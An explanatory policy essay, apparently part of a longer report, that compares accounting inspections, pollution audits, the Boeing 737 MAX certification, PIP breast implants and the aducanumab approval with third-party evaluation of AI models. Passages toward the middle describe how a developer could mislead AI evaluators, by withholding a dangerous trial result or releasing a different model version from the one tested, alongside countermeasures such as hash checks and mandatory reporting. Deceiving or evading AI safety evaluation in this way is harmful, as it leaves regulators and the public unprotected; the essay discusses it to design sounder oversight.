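| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported a deficiency rate of 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

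An audit can be deficient even if the accounts are right. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes an audit of a consumer goods company in which Deloitte did not test any controls over the accuracy of certain prices and used too small a sample to check some of the revenue. The inspectors did not conclude that Deloitte's opinion was incorrect. Inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but not the company's books, so they often cannot tell whether an opinion is correct.

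The rates also do not estimate how often a firm fails across all its audits. Inspectors reviewed 64 Deloitte audits, choosing 48 because they looked risky, 12 at random and 4 for special topics. All three deficient audits came from the risky group. Finding no deficiencies in the 12 random audits is consistent, by the 3/n rule, with a failure rate of up to about 25%.

### Doubts about the improvement

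CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions whether audits improved this much. The Big Four's deficiency rate for 2025 was 8%, but it would have been between 14% and 17% if the recent trend had continued. The SEC had meanwhile replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The article suggests that the board may have removed findings its staff had proposed, but says this is speculation because the law keeps the process secret.

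The firms explain the low rates differently. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the profession's view, describes the results as meaningful progress. Low rates also have a precedent, since the Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020 before rising to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. The sceptics start their trend in 2022, when the rate was unusually high, which makes the later fall look stranger. Even so, nobody outside the process can tell whether audits have improved or inspections have become gentler, and an AI inspectorate that kept its drafts secret would raise the same doubt.

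### Could Gujarat's system work for AI?

A government could introduce central payment for AI audits without first deciding how to test models. It could charge every large developer a fee and pay evaluators from the pool. Anthropic, which pays Accenture directly, has said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The Gujarat results support central payment as part of a package of reforms, but they do not show that it would help if developers could still choose their evaluators.

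Random assignment would be harder, because it needs auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all measuring the same pollutants by the same methods. AI evaluators specialise, so a lottery could assign a biology team to test a model's hacking skills. A government could hold a separate draw for each field, but some fields might have only two or three qualified teams.

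Evaluators also take time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when a client is expensive to learn about. A three-year assignment might be sensible for a frontier developer, with a fixed fee and no right for the developer to dismiss the evaluator over a bad report.

Backchecks have one advantage in AI because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, whereas pollution changes from day to day. A second team can put the same requests to the same version, and should get similar results to the first if both use the same software and the same definition of failure.

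However, a difference between two AI tests is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a difference between two dust readings. A second team may get a higher score simply because it has more time. METR, for example, had limited time when it tested o3.

Paying evaluators to agree with a second team could therefore backfire. Both teams could earn the bonus by running familiar, easy tests, while a team that found an unusual danger might lose it. It would be better to pay bonuses for finding planted faults, like those a government could use to check licensed verifiers. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal in which the employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it.

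There would also be few reviews to check. If six developers each released three major models a year, there would be 18 reviews, and checking 20% of them would mean three or four checks a year. An evaluator that did three of the reviews would have about an even chance of not being checked that year (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51). With so few models, a regulator could retest all of them if it could find enough testers.

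The main difficulty is that few AI tests have an agreed pass mark. An auditor in Gujarat could compare a plant's dust emissions with a limit of 150 milligrams, which the plant had not chosen. Without such a limit, even an honest evaluator on a fixed fee would have passed the model that Calder, the invented developer, tested with 200 biology questions.

### Which accounting rules fit AI?

The certification rule is the easiest to copy. Before each launch, Calder's chief executive could sign a statement that staff had run every promised test and that the company's report included all bad results. She could check this against records and be held responsible if it was false. A statement that the model was safe would be much less useful, because there is no agreed standard for safety.

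Limits on auditors' other business are also easy to write, and they would address Avani Desai's concern about firms that audit controls they designed. But they would shrink an already small pool of evaluators, and a specialist AI firm would find it harder than a large accounting firm to give up a client.

Inspection depends more on settled standards. The PCAOB could fault Deloitte's sample because accounting has written rules on sampling. An inspector of AI audits could check whether an evaluator ran the tests she described, kept her records and disclosed her conflicts of interest. But the inspector would often have no agreed rule for deciding whether 300 requests were enough, or whether the evaluator had tried hard enough to make the model fail.

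Auditing accounts also differs from evaluating a model before release. Accounts mostly describe a year that has ended, and the auditor can look for the invoices and payments behind them, while the evaluator has to predict what millions of users will do with the model. Even in accounting, after more than two decades of inspections, about a third of the inspected audits at BDO and Grant Thornton lacked enough evidence.

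An AI inspectorate would also have to decide what to publish. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. This encourages firms to improve, and new AI evaluators might need a similar period. But in the meantime, customers would not know that the evaluator's methods had been criticized.

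## Who signed and who answered: aircraft, implants and medicines

In 2017 the US aviation regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX, relying partly on Boeing's own employees to check the design. Two crashes later killed 346 people. A German firm certified the quality system of a French company that was filling breast implants with unapproved silicone. In 2021 the US medicines regulator approved an Alzheimer's drug after its outside advisers found the evidence too weak.

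| | Boeing 737 MAX | PIP breast implants | Aducanumab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examined it? | The regulator's engineers, and Boeing employees acting for the regulator | TÜV Rheinland, a private firm chosen by PIP | The regulator's staff and a committee of outside experts |
| Who signed? | The regulator | TÜV certified the quality system; PIP declared that the implants met the rules | The regulator |
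| What went wrong? | Key officials did not know how powerful a piece of software had become | PIP did not use the silicone it had described | The regulator relied on disputed evidence |
| Who answered for it? | Boeing paid a large settlement | PIP's founder went to prison, and French courts found TÜV at fault | The regulator had to defend its decision to Congress |

### Aircraft: Boeing employees who signed for the regulator

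The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States. The agency has too few engineers to check every part, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. At Boeing these employees, known as authorised representatives, check whether a design meets the FAA's rules and sign on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing pays them. The FAA office that supervised them had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

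Delegation has practical advantages, because the people who know an aircraft best usually work for its manufacturer. It had also coincided with a very good safety record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. The panel made no recommendation for or against delegation in general.

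#### The software

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS took its readings from one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally, and do it again after the pilots corrected it.

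Democratic staff in Congress traced the software's history in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The main events were:

- **November 2012.** In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS came on unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.
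- **June 2013.** Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Their minutes warned that calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan.
- **December 2015.** A representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. Boeing kept the design.
- **March 2016.** Two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.
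- **June 2016.** After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings. His colleagues discounted them.
- **March 2017.** The FAA certified the aircraft.

#### Pressure and withheld information

At least four authorised representatives knew about the 10-second test, and the House investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing confirmed that it had no record of sharing the documents containing the result, and argued that no rule required it to. The investigators accepted that in some cases the representatives broke no rule by staying silent.

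In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People who felt pressured may have been more likely to reply, or more afraid to, so the share among all representatives could be higher or lower. But the international panel also found undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that these employees were adequately independent. An engineer could work on a design and later approve it for the FAA.

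Boeing had a strong financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million.

#### What the FAA missed

The FAA also failed to use information it already had. Its flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the inspector general that they had not known, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Boeing sent its formal risk assessments of MCAS in November 2016 and January 2017, only months before certification. FAA managers said this timing was not unusual.

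Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA relied on Boeing to identify the significant changes to the aircraft, and Boeing did not list MCAS among them. FAA engineers therefore concentrated on changes they considered risky, such as the engines and landing gear. Nobody assessed MCAS as a whole, and Shepardson and Freed (2019), in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, quoted an international panel's finding that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate it as "a complete and integrated function".

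Boeing and the FAA nonetheless followed the established certification process, according to the inspector general. The rule on modified aircraft required checks on the changed parts and anything they affected, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the rule did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes. The panel warned that an aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe.

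Taking the work back from Boeing would not have solved every problem, because public officials can sign independently only if their managers let them. The House investigators also described FAA managers overruling their own engineers in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787.

#### After the crashes

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft, but nine days later it ordered new instructions for pilots and relied on them to manage the fault. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

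In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA officials who set pilot training. Most of the money was compensation for airlines, and the criminal penalty was $243.6 million. Prosecutors tried one person, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In November 2025, a judge dismissed the charge against Boeing at the government's request, after the two sides reached a new agreement.

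Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of undue pressure on representatives, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The smaller estimate of the Southwest discount is about 165 times that amount.

Congress changed the law on 27 December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee describes as a response to the crashes. The Act kept delegation, but it requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA a say in who its representatives are, and allows higher penalties for pressuring them.

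For the MAX's return to service, the FAA kept the decisions on the redesigned parts for itself, according to HSToday. But investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and two are still listed as open, including one to update the rule on modified aircraft.

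#### Delegated sign-off for AI

No AI developer's employees currently sign safety certificates on a government's behalf, but an agency short of experts might be tempted to copy the FAA. Suppose an agency authorised an engineer at Calder, the invented developer, to certify the company's safety tests. She confirms that staff asked the model all 200 biology questions, but she knows that in an informal trial it guided an amateur through dangerous laboratory work. Her certificate is accurate, but the agency learns nothing about the trial unless she has a duty to report it.

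The history of the MAX suggests that such an engineer should have to report any serious safety concern directly to the agency, even if no rule covers it. The agency would also need to decide for itself which changes to a model are important. If Calder could describe a new ability as an extension of an old one, officials might never examine it.

### Implants: a certificate for the quality system

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants in many countries. EU law required it to involve a notified body, the kind of private certifier that also has a role under the AI Act. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to ensure that every implant matched the approved design. PIP itself declared that its implants met the legal requirements.

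The design specified medical silicone, but PIP filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance, which let PIP's staff hide the evidence. TÜV did not test finished implants or check PIP's purchase records. The French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP became insolvent.

A certificate for a quality system is useful if the company follows the system. But a patient could easily have taken TÜV's involvement to mean that someone had checked the implant itself.

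#### What the EU court decided

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a notified body.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) answered in three parts:

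1. A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records.
2. If it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations, including deciding whether the certificate could stand.
3. Its work was meant to protect patients, but national law would decide whether patients could claim money from it.

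The second duty depends heavily on the first. A certifier that never makes a surprise visit or inspects the accounts is less likely to find the evidence that would oblige it to investigate further. A diligent certifier might do these checks anyway, but it would spend money on work the law did not require, and a competitor could offer the manufacturer a cheaper, less intrusive service.

#### Two countries, two answers

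Because the EU court left liability to national law, similar claims could succeed in one country and fail in another. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017 because she had not shown that TÜV had evidence that should have prompted further checks. But in 2020 the same court accepted that patients could in principle sue a notified body that neglected its duties.

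French courts took longer and changed direction twice. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable to French victims, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court reversed that judgment in 2015. France's highest civil court set the reversal aside in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where the appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021, 11 years after the authorities discovered the fraud.

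PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, who was most responsible, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud. That did not compensate patients, and the insolvent company could not, which is why so many sued the certifier. About 300,000 women worldwide are thought to have received PIP implants. If each had a valid claim for the €40,000 that Schmitt sought, the total would be €12 billion, far more than a certification firm could be expected to pay.

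#### Checking that the product is the one on file

The EU tightened its rules in 2017. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of some products. These visits can be infrequent, but a manufacturer can no longer be sure of having time to hide its materials.

An AI developer could mislead an evaluator in a similar way by submitting one version of a model for testing and releasing another. This would be easier to detect than the wrong silicone, because the evaluator could compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the tested model's files and compare it with the hash of the files on the developer's servers. Even a tiny change to the files would produce a different hash. The evaluator would need access to the servers, and would have to check separately that the developer had not changed the filters and instructions around the model.

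An audit of a developer's procedures, like the one Illinois will require, has the same limited scope as TÜV's certificate. But the Illinois auditor will have the right to see the developer's records, so it should be harder for her to justify not reading them. It would also help customers if her report stated prominently that she had not tested the models.

### Medicines: public advice that the regulator can reject

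A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new medicine in the United States. FDA staff review the company's trials. For difficult decisions, the agency can also consult an advisory committee of outside experts, such as doctors and statisticians, and often a patient representative. The FDA chooses the members, checks them for conflicts of interest and writes the questions they consider. Members discuss the evidence in public and vote, but the FDA makes the decision and can reject their advice.

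#### How often the FDA disagrees

Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross compared the votes of FDA advisory committees with the agency's decisions from 2008 to 2015. They reported in the *Milbank Quarterly* in 2019 that the agency departed from its committees' recommendations 22% of the time. In about three-quarters of those cases, the FDA was stricter than its advisers.

A 2023 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, by Joseph Daval and colleagues, covered prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA disagreed with its advisory committees in only 12% of cases. The FDA approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported, but also about a third of those they opposed. The two studies covered different products and years and counted disagreements differently, which probably explains much of the difference in their results.

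Neither figure applies to all medicines, because the FDA tends to consult committees about hard cases. Both show that non-binding advice can have considerable influence. But in the later study, the FDA agreed with favourable votes much more often than unfavourable ones, so the advisers had less influence when they opposed a drug.

#### The evidence on aducanumab

Aducanumab, made by the American company Biogen, removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two large trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested that neither would succeed. Biogen then analysed the complete data and found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than patients on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit.

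Relying on the better of two trials makes a false result more likely. Suppose a drug does nothing, and each trial has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one of the two shows a benefit is

1 − 0.975² ≈ 0.049

or about 5%, which is almost double the risk for a single trial. The early stopping added further uncertainty. Biogen argued that the failed trial had an explanation, since fewer of its patients had received the full high dose for long enough. This was possible, but Biogen proposed it after seeing the results, and testing it properly would have required another trial.

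In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the successful trial could reasonably serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA's statistical reviewers were also unconvinced, although senior staff in its neurology office viewed the evidence more favourably.

#### Approval on different grounds

The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 under its accelerated approval procedure, which allows it to rely on an indirect sign, in this case the removal of amyloid, if it considers the sign reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. Biogen had to run another trial to confirm that benefit.

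The committee had never voted on this argument because the FDA had not asked about it. Three members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later worked on the 2023 study, but its counts of votes and approvals do not depend on his opinion of this case.

The FDA's reasoning had some basis. Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, later slowed decline by 27% in a large trial, and an advisory committee supported it unanimously in 2023. But that result was not available in 2021, and it did not show that aducanumab had the same effect. The FDA could have asked its committee about the accelerated route before using it.

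#### What the public vote changed

The vote did not stop the approval, but doctors and insurers knew about it. The Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital group, declined to give patients the drug. In 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, agreed to pay for it only in clinical trials. Few patients received the drug, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling it and end the confirmatory trial. Factors other than the vote also contributed, including the initial price of $56,000 a year and the risk of brain swelling.

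The FDA was responsible for the approval and had to explain it to Congress. A House investigation in 2022 criticised unusually close cooperation between the agency and Biogen, including contacts that officials had not properly recorded. The committee members had opposed the approval, and the public record of their vote made clear that they were not responsible for it.

Outside evaluators of AI models could be in the same position if developers or governments had to publish the evaluators' advice before release. The evaluators would also need some control over which questions they were asked. If Calder asked them only whether its filters blocked 99% of known attacks, they could not vote on whether the model should be available at all.

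### Where the comparison with AI fails

Researchers disagree about how much AI rules should borrow from other industries. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe some who would apply existing safety controls with few changes, and others who would choose a different tool for each kind of harm. The paper favours the second approach and also cites aviation's third-party validation as a model for AI. In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, however, the manufacturer's own employees did much of the checking.

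The most important difference is that an AI model can be dangerous before its release, as METR and Kierans et al. both point out. An uncertified airliner in a hangar poses little risk to the public, and a batch of bad implants harms nobody until surgeons use it. Approval at the point of sale would therefore protect the public less well from AI than from bad implants.

AI models also change much faster than aircraft. Boeing applied for certification of the MAX on 30 June 2012 and received it on 8 March 2017, 1,712 days later. A developer that releases a major model every 110 days would release about 15 in that time. If a regulator took as long to review an AI model, the developer would have replaced the model years before it was approved. But more time does not guarantee a good review, since the FAA had more than four years and still missed the importance of MCAS.

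Harm from a released AI model may also be harder to trace than the cause of an air crash. Investigators of the two MAX crashes had flight recorders, wreckage and a similar pattern of faults in both. If criminals use a model to plan an attack, investigators may never learn which model it was, or whether the attackers could have managed without it. That would make it hard for a regulator to decide whether to withdraw the model, and for a court to decide whether the developer should pay damages.

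Finally, withdrawing an AI model can be much easier or much harder than withdrawing these products. The FAA had to ground aircraft around the country, and women with PIP implants needed surgery to remove them. A developer can switch off a model that it runs itself, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall published weights.
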